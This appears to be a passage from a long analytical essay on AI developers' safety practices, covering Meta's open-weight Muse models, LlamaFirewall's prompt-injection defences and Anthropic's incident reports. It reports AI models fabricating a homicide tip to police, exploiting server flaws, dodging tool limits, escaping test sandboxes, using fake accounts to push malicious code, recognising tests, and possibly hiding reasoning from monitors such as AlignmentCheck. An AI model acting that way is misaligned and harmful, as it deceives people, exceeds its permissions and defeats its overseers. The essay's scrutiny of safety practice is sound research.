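| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed at launch; Meta would not say whether it would open the weights |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Through Meta's paid developer services; closed |
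| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Weights, under Meta's own licence with some commercial limits |

Muse Spark Open is the promised version 1.2, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. Version 1.2 was the most advanced model Meta offered in August, according to Nolan's *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026). Muse Wonder had overtaken it by the time anyone could download the weights.

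Alexandr Wang, who runs the division, said that for security and performance reasons, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg. The security reason fits the 2025 letter. The performance reason is harder to interpret, but competition probably matters. In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that even a two-month lead over rivals is "incredibly valuable". Meta also now offers its Muse models to outside developers, some of them paying subscribers, so his 2024 argument that Meta loses nothing by being open is now weaker.

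European law may have been another motive. Kitson points out that the EU's AI Act exempts open models from some documentation duties. But the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so it "stops exactly where frontier models start", as Constantin (2026) puts it in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. The exemption is therefore a better explanation for Glimmer than for a model with 816 billion parameters.

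Meta's practice now resembles that of Google, which opens the weights of its Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed. Of the two companies, Meta has opened the larger model, which it says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) runs on two high-end desktop computers.

The same announcement briefly covers safety. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights would be public, and said the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework. It published a model card that day and promised a full evaluation report "soon". It would have been better to publish the report first, while people could still use it to argue against the release, which Meta can't take back. The extra training also offers limited protection, because Meta provides software for retraining the model and someone could use the same methods to remove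 the safety training.

### The August 2026 essay

In his 2025 letter, Zuckerberg treated safety as a reason for caution about open models. The following year, in his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he argued that spreading the technology is the main thing that will keep people safe.

He argued that if only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, that person could break into almost anything. If everyone had one, he said, people would use them to repair every system, and the world would be more secure than it is today. He mentioned that companies handling security incidents, such as Hugging Face, had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities.

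The thought experiment compares one person having the technology with everyone having it at once. Real releases fall in between, because an attacker can use a new model on the first day, while a hospital may take months to update its software. Zuckerberg partly accepted this. He sensibly proposed that developers give the US government unfinished versions of new models during training, along with engineers, so that it could secure critical systems early.

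Biology is a harder case for Zuckerberg's theory, because human bodies can't be patched as quickly as software. He wrote that there were few precedents to show how likely AI-assisted attacks are. He wanted governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster, and said that if harmful examples began to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". A company that sells access to a model can change its filters or withdraw the model, but Meta can't do either for weights people have already downloaded. For open models, this policy therefore means waiting for evidence that may come too late to act on.

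Zuckerberg thought the greatest risk of losing control of AI came from leading companies training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. Anthropic has done this with at least one internal model, and gave safety as a reason for restricting Mythos. Kitson contrasts Zuckerberg's similar remarks on a podcast with Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed. The contrast is real but smaller than it looks, because customers can use Muse Wonder. However, they can't inspect it or keep a copy that Meta doesn't control, and Zuckerberg's balance of power seemed to need independent copies.

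Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the whole plan. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta had chosen a path of "human replacement and disempowerment", and that governments should arrange a pause in advanced AI development. Many competing superintelligent agents could still leave people powerless if the agents stopped serving them. Zuckerberg would presumably reply that people must direct most of the world's computing power, but he did not explain who could make every developer comply.

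The essay improves on the 2025 letter by saying who decides. Meta's independent directors are to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg wrote that he should not be the sole decision-maker, but he still controls most of the shareholder votes that elect those directors, so they may find it hard to refuse him. The new structure also covers only models. He promised to "resume releasing some open source models" but made no promise about publishing safety research.

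### Llama Guard and the security benchmarks

Meta has also released safety tools that developers can add to their own products, whether or not they use Meta's models.

Developers pass each request and answer through Llama Guard, a language model that labels them safe or unsafe according to a list of forbidden subjects. Developers can change the list. Meta says the fourth version, from the spring of 2025, also checks images.

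CyberSecEval is a set of tests rather than a filter. Developers use it to check, for instance, whether a model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks. The fourth edition also tests defensive skills, such as repairing a vulnerable program. A good score is little evidence that the model is honest with the people who run it.

### How LlamaFirewall works

LlamaFirewall, which Sahana Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, protects AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. Agents are especially vulnerable to prompt injection. For example, when a user asks an agent to compare hotels, one hotel's website might contain hidden text telling the agent to send the user's emails to a stranger. The agent may mistake this text for an instruction from the user. An ordinary content filter may miss the text because it contains nothing violent or obscene.

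Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall* describes three checks, which would apply to this case as follows:

1. **PromptGuard 2 reads what comes in.** This small model scans the user's request and the hotel's web page for phrases typical of an attack. It is fast enough to run on everything the agent reads.
2. **AlignmentCheck reads the agent's reasoning.** A larger language model compares the agent's written reasoning with the user's original request. If the agent was comparing hotels and now plans to export emails, something has probably hijacked it, and the developer's system can stop it before it acts.
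3. **CodeShield reads the code the agent writes.** If the agent produces a program, CodeShield compares it with known patterns of insecure code before anyone runs it.

Meta tested the first two on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to hijack agents during 97 ordinary tasks. The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) gives the results.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
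| --- | --- |
| None | 17.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% |
| Both | 1.75% |

Using both cut successful attacks by 90%. If the two checks missed attacks independently of each other, the combined rate should have been lower still:

$$17.6\% \times \frac{7.5}{17.6} \times \frac{2.9}{17.6} \approx 1.2\%$$

The actual figure is 1.75%, so adding a second filter helps a little less than multiplying the rates would predict. This suggests that some attacks are hard for both checks to catch.

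With both checks running, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell to 42.7%, which The Daily Pac describes as a modest drop. AlignmentCheck also needs more computing power, because a large model has to read along while the agent works. In a separate test of CodeShield, 96% of its warnings were correct, and it found 79% of the insecure code.

These results probably overstate how well the filters would do against a determined attacker. Meta trained PromptGuard 2 on a large collection of known attacks, so, like most of the defences Carlini examined in 2018, it may fail against new ones. Anyone can download it and try new wordings until one gets through. In *Llama Protections*, Meta tells developers that no single guardrail prevents all risks and advises combining several.

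In October 2025 Meta published advice for limiting the damage from prompt injection even when the attack isn't recognised. Under its *Agents Rule of Two*, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or sending information out. For example, an agent that reads strangers' websites and the user's emails would not be able to send anything, so a successful injection would do much less damage. Many of the most useful agents need all three abilities, though, and Meta wants a person to supervise those.

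### Filters and alignment research

*guardscope* (2026) classes both Llama Guard and LlamaFirewall as guardrails, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. The paper covers which actions such controls check. Llama Guard and LlamaFirewall are safety tools, but they differ from alignment research, which studies what a model will try to do and why.

The name AlignmentCheck blurs this distinction. The tool looks for an agent whose plans have departed from its user's goal, and it might well have flagged the models in Anthropic's blackmail study, because they wrote out their reasoning. But a warning would only have stopped one action in one conversation, without showing when or why models resort to blackmail. AlignmentCheck also relies on agents writing down what they intend, so a model that had learned to hide its plans could get past it.

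The difference between filters and changes to a model's own behaviour is larger when the weights are open. Filters sit outside the model, so a criminal who downloads Muse Spark Open can leave them out. Changes to the model's behaviour are included in the download, although a skilled person can undo them. Llama Guard and LlamaFirewall mainly protect honest developers and their customers, which is useful but does little to prevent the misuse that critics of open weights fear most.

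Zuckerberg now defines alignment as helping each person achieve "their goals, not ours", within legal and safety limits. Under that definition, most of the problem is keeping an agent working towards its user's goals, and AlignmentCheck is close to an alignment test. Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind also worry about models that pursue goals no person gave them. Zuckerberg argued that once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. This is much too optimistic, because users can report only the failures they notice, and people have often adopted products that served them badly.

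### The Virtue AI hires and later research

In June 2026 Meta hired people from Virtue AI, which sold businesses automated red teaming, guardrails for running systems, and tools for AI governance. Co-founder Sanmi Koyejo went to FAIR, and Axios reported that his fellow co-founders Bo Li and Dawn Song were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs with members of their team. In an internal memo explaining the hires, Meta said it was shipping AI products to billions of people and building more capable agents, and that keeping them safe was "foundational".

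Most of this expertise is in securing products, so the hires could easily lead to a better LlamaFirewall without outsiders learning much about whether Muse models are aligned. Li and Song report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the division. Research teams usually publish more than product teams, and if that holds here, Koyejo's work at FAIR is more likely to become public than Li's or Song's.

The division has since published some work closer to alignment, including FAIR's HackBench, and Meta's framework for advanced AI now covers loss of control as well as weapons and hacking. However, HackBench tests models as monitors. Outsiders need experiments on Muse Wonder itself to learn whether it would cheat or deceive its users when nobody was attacking it. Because the model's weights are closed, only Meta can run the most thorough experiments.

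## Safety reports and incident disclosures about their own models

People who can't run their own experiments on a closed model have to rely on what its developer reports. Developers usually publish a model card or system card with each major model. Anthropic also writes risk reports, in which it gathers the evidence on its models and judges how dangerous they are overall. It tried out the format in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that Anthropic's models' own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe to be very low but not negligible.

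A company risks more by publishing such a report than by publishing most research papers, because the report concerns a product it sells. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, when operating a computer in tests, had sometimes knowingly helped "in small ways" with efforts towards chemical weapons. NDTV covered the report under the headline *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. A rival that had run the same test and published nothing would have avoided that coverage.

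Timing also matters more for a safety report, because people need it when they are deciding whether to use or restrict the model. A paper on interpretability is nearly as useful three months late. Outsiders often can't repeat the safety tests, because developers run some of them on unreleased versions or with the usual safeguards switched off. The evidence for an incident may also be a log that only the company holds.

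### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish such reports for every major public model more powerful than the existing best, and to include tests for dangerous capabilities where it could responsibly disclose them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised public transparency about its safety evaluations. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote the exception to the Seoul promise. A company could withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but it was still supposed to share the details with its own government.

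| 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late March | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview", without a model card |
| 2 April | A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" |
| Mid-April | Google published a six-page model card, three weeks after the release |
| May | Google said a more detailed technical report would come with the final version |
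| Late June | A longer report appeared |
| 29 August | Fortune reported that 60 UK lawmakers had signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises |

Google's explanation relied on the model being a "preview". It seems to have considered the full report due when the final version came out, although the public could already use the model and Google was advertising it as its most capable yet. Under that interpretation, a developer can postpone its report for as long as it calls the model a preview.

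In their letter, which the campaign group PauseAI published, the lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access and to publish safety evaluations on a set timeline, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). They also asked it to name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested each model, and to say when they tested it.

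Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was one of the testers of Gemini 2.5. In April, its spokesperson had not answered Fortune's question about government testing. An earlier answer seems unlikely to have exposed any risk or commercial secret.

If Google tested the model before release, as it said, the delay left the public less informed but did not reduce the testing. Outsiders could not check Google's claim at the time. The delay also shows how differently a company can treat research and reporting. In the same week that the spokesperson called the report forthcoming, Google DeepMind published its 145-page plan for AGI safety, but it had not yet released the six-page report on the model people were using.

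Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Around the launch, it published a model card and a separate report on tests under its Frontier Safety Framework. In the launch announcement, it named the UK institute and three companies, Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, among those that had early access or assessed the model. Google thus disclosed much of what the lawmakers had requested about testers, but not the exact dates.

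### Meta's reports on Llama 4 and Muse Spark

Meta's model card for Llama 4, from the same spring as Gemini 2.5 Pro, was about as brief as Google's, and Nolan notes that safety researchers criticised it too. The missing tests mattered somewhat less for Llama 4, because anyone could download the model and run them. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, so outsiders could not do the same, and Meta's own account of the model mattered more.

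Meta disclosed at the launch that the outside evaluator Apollo Research had found Muse Spark more likely to recognise that it was being tested than any other model Apollo had observed. This awareness makes the other alignment results less reliable, as it did in Anthropic's blackmail study. Meta did not think the finding was a reason to withhold the model.

Meta had run its tests under its framework for advanced AI. Under the first version, from February 2025, Meta would not release a model it judged high-risk and would stop developing one it judged a critical risk. Outsiders need the test results to tell whether Meta applied those thresholds properly. Meta released Muse Spark Open before its full evaluation report, much as Google had done with Gemini in 2025, but Google, unlike Meta, could have withdrawn its model if the report had revealed a problem.

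### Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic publishes some reports that aren't tied to a release. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes what Claude did on real websites during tests and internal work. Claude exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers and bypassed tokens or fees that protected data. It also submitted sensitive forms and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

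In the case that got the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Claude wrote in its tip that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description of the killer.

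According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Claude sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the company told the police on 7 October, two days before it published the report. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. The delay was 81 days, and for the first 72 Anthropic apparently didn't know about the tip, so a stricter reporting deadline would have helped much less than better monitoring. Nine days is still a long time to leave a false witness statement in police records.

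Anthropic said the incidents had minimal real-world impact. In Philadelphia, the impact was minimal because the tip was marked as spam and no investigator received it. The police likewise said their own safeguards had limited the harm.

Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in the report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Persistence explains the link shorteners well but the false tip poorly, since nothing was blocking the model and nobody had forbidden it to fill in forms. Claude apparently made up a witness statement because that was the obvious thing to type in the box, which is arguably more troubling than persistence.

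Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The second reason makes sense for a flawed server, but less for a public tip form. Readers could learn more about this case because the Philadelphia police issued their own statement.

### How Anthropic found incidents it had missed

The October report followed more serious disclosures. On 30 July Anthropic had described three incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had left the connection open. Anthropic searched for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment.

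Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that also involved internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

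A competitor's disclosure led Anthropic to find three incidents, and preparing for an outside reviewer led it to find a fourth. These discoveries are probably the best practical argument for incident reports, and a research paper on reward hacking wouldn't have had quite the same effect. They are also a reason for caution about the final count, because Anthropic relied on Claude to recognise bad behaviour by Claude.

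Anthropic was unusually specific about its mistakes in a follow-up on 31 August. It said it had relied too heavily on test environments being set up correctly, with few other protections if they weren't. Some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide its thinking. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about such environments as false alarms.

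Anthropic also tested whether these defects could have caused the behaviour by training a large model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible, then putting it in simulated versions of recent incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside systems. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The results support what the company's 2025 experiments had suggested, that cheating in training can lead to wider misbehaviour, but they don't establish what caused the July incidents.

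Other developers can't rerun the experiment without those 80 environments, but they can check their own training for the same faults and use the rules Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow. One rule is to tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the second statement is false, the model may conclude that everything it finds online is part of the simulation.

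### Testing by the UK AI Security Institute

On 4 August 2026 the UK institute reported an incident of its own. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). This disclosure came from a government tester, which had no product to protect but did have to admit that it had lost control of its own test.

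Five weeks later, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. People in Britain feared that only the US government would get to review frontier models. Anthropic had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after the July incidents but said on 31 August that they had resumed, so the pause does not obviously explain the refusal.

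Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they more often realised they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, good results on a model card would be much less reassuring.

A developer could respond by leaving doubtful results out. Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios, including an attempted murder, because the model's responses had often described the scenarios as tests. Anthropic did not trust the results to reflect real behaviour. This is a good reason not to headline a reassuring number, but the company could have published the number with that warning. Readers could then have compared it with later models' results,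 and with what Haiku 4.5 did when it reached the Philadelphia tip form.

### What the frameworks promise to publish

Each of the three companies has a frontier safety framework, and these documents differ in what they say about publishing.

Anthropic has the most definite reporting schedule. Under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2026, it publishes a risk report every three to six months, in addition to the system card for each model. A regular schedule is useful because an internal model can be dangerous even if it is never released, and because a missed report is easy to notice.

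Google's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework focused more on telling governments. If a model reached one of the framework's critical capability levels and posed a serious risk that Google had not dealt with, the company aimed to inform the appropriate authorities. It might include test results, subject to confidentiality. A government can act on such a warning faster than the public can, but customers might never hear about it. In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it planned to keep sharing relevant information through model cards and research papers, which it had already been doing. Like Anthropic's commitment to a "steady stream" of safety research, this plan would be hard to break.

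Anthropic also says that when it redacts a risk report, its internal Stress-Testing Team, its wider technical staff and some outside reviewers can still read the removed text. It asks all the reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. Hundreds of pages with passages missing are easier to trust if people who have seen those passages can object, though how much this helps depends on whether their objections reach the public.

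Anthropic corrects these reports openly. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the risk report on Mythos Preview, has a changelog showing that three days after publication the company clarified that its red team had attacked one key part of its monitoring system, not the whole system. The difference is substantial for anyone deciding how far to rely on the monitoring, and a quiet edit would have hidden the original mistake.

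In METR's review of the August 2026 risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The reviewers relied on the internal risk report alone and called their review relatively lightweight. I see no reason to doubt their account, but the veto is a weakness because readers would not necessarily have learned about a review that Anthropic had stopped.

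Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced a stronger arrangement. A METR team was starting to get the employee-like access that Amodei had promised, and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to read that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants them to own no shares in the developer they assess and not to depend on it financially. METR reviewers expected different terms for their future work with Anthropic, and it matters a lot whether those terms still include a veto.

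### Joe Benton and Josh Engels

Some of the people who will do this checking used to work for the companies. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind. *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that both were moving to independent safety research after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems.

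In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that many of his old colleagues were terrified by the systems they were building, but felt trapped in a race in which stopping would only give the lead to less careful people. He did not accuse his colleagues of hiding results. He argued that competition leads every company to spend too little on safety. He thought luck was part of the reason Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

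Benton's case for leaving is based on how little outsiders can see of frontier AI development. He would like the world to limit the pace of AI progress, but doubts that politicians will act while the frontier is "invisible to everyone outside the companies". A developer could lose control of its systems, or let AI take over the work of improving itself, without the public knowing. He wants stricter reporting of incidents and near-misses, minimum standards for safety frameworks, and independent checks that companies meet those standards.

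Benton also wants companies to disclose how fast their models' capabilities are improving and how close the companies are to building AI that improves itself. Despite some tension, this is compatible with Anthropic's rule on capabilities research, because a company can report that its models now do in an hour what took them a day last spring without explaining how it trained them. Competitors could still learn from the report what is possible, as they could from Anthropic's 3-SAT paper, but Anthropic evidently considered that acceptable.

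Reporting near-misses may be the most valuable part of his proposal. The false tip was close to a near-miss, because it reached a real police website but no detective. Companies have little reason to volunteer such cases, since nobody was harmed and nobody will complain. A rule that applied to every developer would also reduce the penalty for being the only company in the news.

### Sharing with competitors but not the public

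Developers can also tell one another about dangers privately. In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said his company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). He compared this to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades.

Some information is better shared privately than published. If one company discovers a way to get bomb-making instructions out of most chatbots, its competitors need the details that day, and the public is better off if nobody else has them until the developers fix the problem. Companies may also be more candid with other engineers than in a document that journalists and lawyers will read.

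The legal position is uncertain because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on. Lehane said that collective safety mattered more than getting an exemption first. Benton thinks companies that agreed to hold back together would currently risk prosecution or lawsuits. Kitson describes a proposal in Congress for a limited exemption covering data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, which are mostly dangers from people. As described, the proposal doesn't clearly cover a finding that a model sabotages its own developer's work, the kind of behavior Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's alignment teams look for.

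The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies have since planned something more permanent, a safety standards body that they would run themselves, without government oversight, and hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Common standards could solve the problem that Gemini 2.5 Pro exposed if they defined what counts as a release and set a deadline for the report. But a body run by the developers could just as easily adopt whatever its slowest member already does. If information circulates only among members, academics, smaller developers and possibly Meta won't receive it.

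Lehane's comparison with aviation omits public accident investigations. Airlines do share safety data confidentially, but after a serious accident, government investigators examine the wreckage and publish their findings, even if the airline objects. METR may eventually do something similar for AI, but for now it can investigate only the companies that give it access.

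## Open weights and open safety research

Releasing a model's weights and publishing safety research are different kinds of openness. A developer can release weights but publish very little about the model's dangers, or publish detailed research on a model that nobody outside can download. Meta came close to equating the two when it released Muse Spark Open and called open-weight models "part of how safety work advances across the field". Open weights do allow anyone who downloads them to investigate the model without asking its developer.

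### Four releases

| | Developer published substantial safety research on the model | Developer published little |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Open weights** | Gemma 3 with Gemma Scope 2 (Google) | Llama 4 (Meta) |
| **Closed weights** | Claude 3.5 Haiku with the circuit-tracing papers (Anthropic) | Muse Spark on its launch day (Meta) |

People can download Gemma 3 in five sizes, and Google later released tools for studying the internal workings of all five.

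Anthropic keeps Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights private, but it published its circuit-tracing method, code for applying it to other companies' models, its findings, and the method's failure rate.

Anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download Llama 4, which came with a very short model card. Llama Guard 4, released the same spring, is a separate filter and reveals little about Llama 4 itself. Outsiders who have a model's weights can investigate some of what its developer hasn't published. For example, researchers outside Meta built Llama Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for the older Llama 3.1 8B.

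Muse Spark fits its place in the table only for its first twenty days. When Meta launched the model on 8 April 2026, it kept it closed and published only a summary of its safety tests. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 28 April, gives much more detail. For example, Meta followed up on the finding that the model often recognised tests, and found evidence that this had affected its behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. The report moves Muse Spark much closer to Claude's place in the table, although one model's test results are less useful to other developers than a method.

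Placing whole companies in the table would be misleading, because Google releases Gemma's weights but keeps Gemini closed, and Meta now has both open and closed models in the Muse family. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which covers a closed version, runs to more than 110 pages and includes interviews with the model about its training. Meta released Muse Spark Open with only a model card, so the fuller report covers the version that Meta could still withdraw.

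### How weights help safety research

Much of what researchers know about how safeguards fail comes from attacking models they could download. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that existing kinds of safety training had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of further training by an attacker. Researchers need to be able to change a model's weights to test this properly. The result also matters to developers of closed models, because someone who stole their weights could remove the safety training in the same way.

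Researchers depend on whoever releases weights, including companies that publish little safety research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, said that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

A model's size limits who benefits. Muse Glimmer runs on a computer with a single consumer graphics card, as Davison (2026) notes in *Meta launches open AI model*, so a student could experiment on it. The two desktop computers that can run Muse Spark Open have up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, and retraining the model takes far more memory. A university that is allowed to study a model this large may still be unable to afford most of the interesting experiments.

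### What Gemma Scope 2 contains

On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of small trained networks that translate Gemma 3's internal activity into features a person may be able to recognise. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of these networks.

| Tool | Where it works | What it helps a researcher see |
| --- | --- | --- |
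| Sparse autoencoders | Three places in every layer, for all five sizes | Which features are active at one point in the model |
| Transcoders | Every layer, for all five sizes | How one layer turns some features into others |
| Crosscoders | Four layers at once, for all five sizes | Features that are spread over several layers |
| Cross-layer transcoders | All layers together, for the two smallest sizes only | How a computation runs through the whole model |

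A sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the model, whereas a transcoder imitates a step of the computation. Each layer of Gemma contains a small network that takes in a list of numbers, $x$, and produces another list, $y$. The transcoder learns to predict $y$ by way of a long list of features, $f$:

$$f=\text{JumpReLU}(W_1x+b_1), \qquad \hat{y}=W_2f+b_2+W_3x$$

JumpReLU sets every number below a learned threshold to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. The shortcut term $W_3x$ handles the simplest part of the layer's work, leaving $f$ to represent the rest. Training brings the prediction $\hat{y}$ as close as possible to $y$. Because $f$ comes between the layer's input and its output, a researcher can work out which features in one layer activate which features in the next.

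Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total to make these tools, according to *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). Few universities could have made them. The licence lets anyone, including competitors, reuse the tools if they give credit.

Google DeepMind also relied on research by Anthropic, which keeps its models' weights private. Anthropic had introduced crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders and published how they work. McDougall and colleagues trained their own on Gemma 3. They generally replicated Anthropic's finding that cross-layer transcoders give simpler graphs of a model's reasoning than ordinary transcoders do. This gave Anthropic an independent check of its method from a competitor, on a model that anyone can use to repeat the comparison.

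### What a researcher can do with it

Suppose a researcher finds a trick that gets Gemma 3 to write a scam email it would normally refuse to write. She could investigate in three steps:

1. **Compare the features.** She runs the request with and without the trick and lists the features that are active each time. Google DeepMind's announcement shows one that responds to online scams and fraudulent emails. If this feature is active both times, the model probably recognised the scam and something later went wrong.
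2. **Change a feature and run the model again.** In one of Google DeepMind's examples, turning up a set of "pirate" features makes a model that normally denies having preferences answer as a pirate. If turning up a feature linked to refusal makes Gemma refuse again, the researcher has good evidence that the trick works by suppressing it.
3. **Trace the cause.** She uses the transcoders to draw a graph of which features led to the answer, and looks for the point where the two runs diverge.

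Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends sparse autoencoders with about 262,000 features for the first kind of work, and transcoders with only about 16,000 for tracing, because tracing can require a very large amount of computation. Beginners can use Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) to explore safety-related features of the largest chat model in a web browser. An outsider could find the trick on Gemini or Claude but couldn't carry out any of the three steps.

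Outsiders have already used the tools to study their own questions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) studies what further training does to a model, which is close to one of the problems McDougall and colleagues hoped others would take up.

People usually learn what a feature means from a label that an AI system wrote after seeing examples. Google DeepMind tested such labels by asking a model to use them to predict which passages would activate the feature. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), by outside researchers, tests whether labels still hold when the text changes language, script or wording. The researchers worked mainly with the largest Gemma 3 model and found the same overall pattern when they repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. They needed Meta's weights to check whether the result was peculiar to Google's tools.

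Google DeepMind was fairly modest about Gemma Scope 2, saying in the announcement that the team had already moved away from basic research on sparse autoencoders after its own negative results. McDougall and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of these tools, and they invite outsiders to test them against simpler methods. Google DeepMind also says it is essential to study behaviour that appears only in larger models, but the cross-layer transcoders exist only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. Even the largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Muse Spark Open, so findings about Gemma may not apply to the most capable models.

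The same tools could help an attacker find the features behind a refusal and turn them off. That adds little danger, because an attacker with the weights can usually remove the refusals more easily by briefly retraining the model.

### Weights that nobody can withdraw

Google could withdraw Gemini, but it can't take back Gemma's weights or a published paper. Releasing the weights is the greater risk, because someone who wants to misuse a paper still has to build something from it.

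A safety test of a closed model may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if its weights were public. In its April report, Meta concluded that its mitigations and deployment safeguards had reduced Muse Spark's catastrophic risks to an acceptable level for release in Meta AI, the company's own assistant. In June, it relied on the same protections for a stronger mode of the model, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026). These protections don't constrain someone who downloads the weights, so before an open release the developer needs to know how dangerous the model is without them.

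### The July 2026 letter

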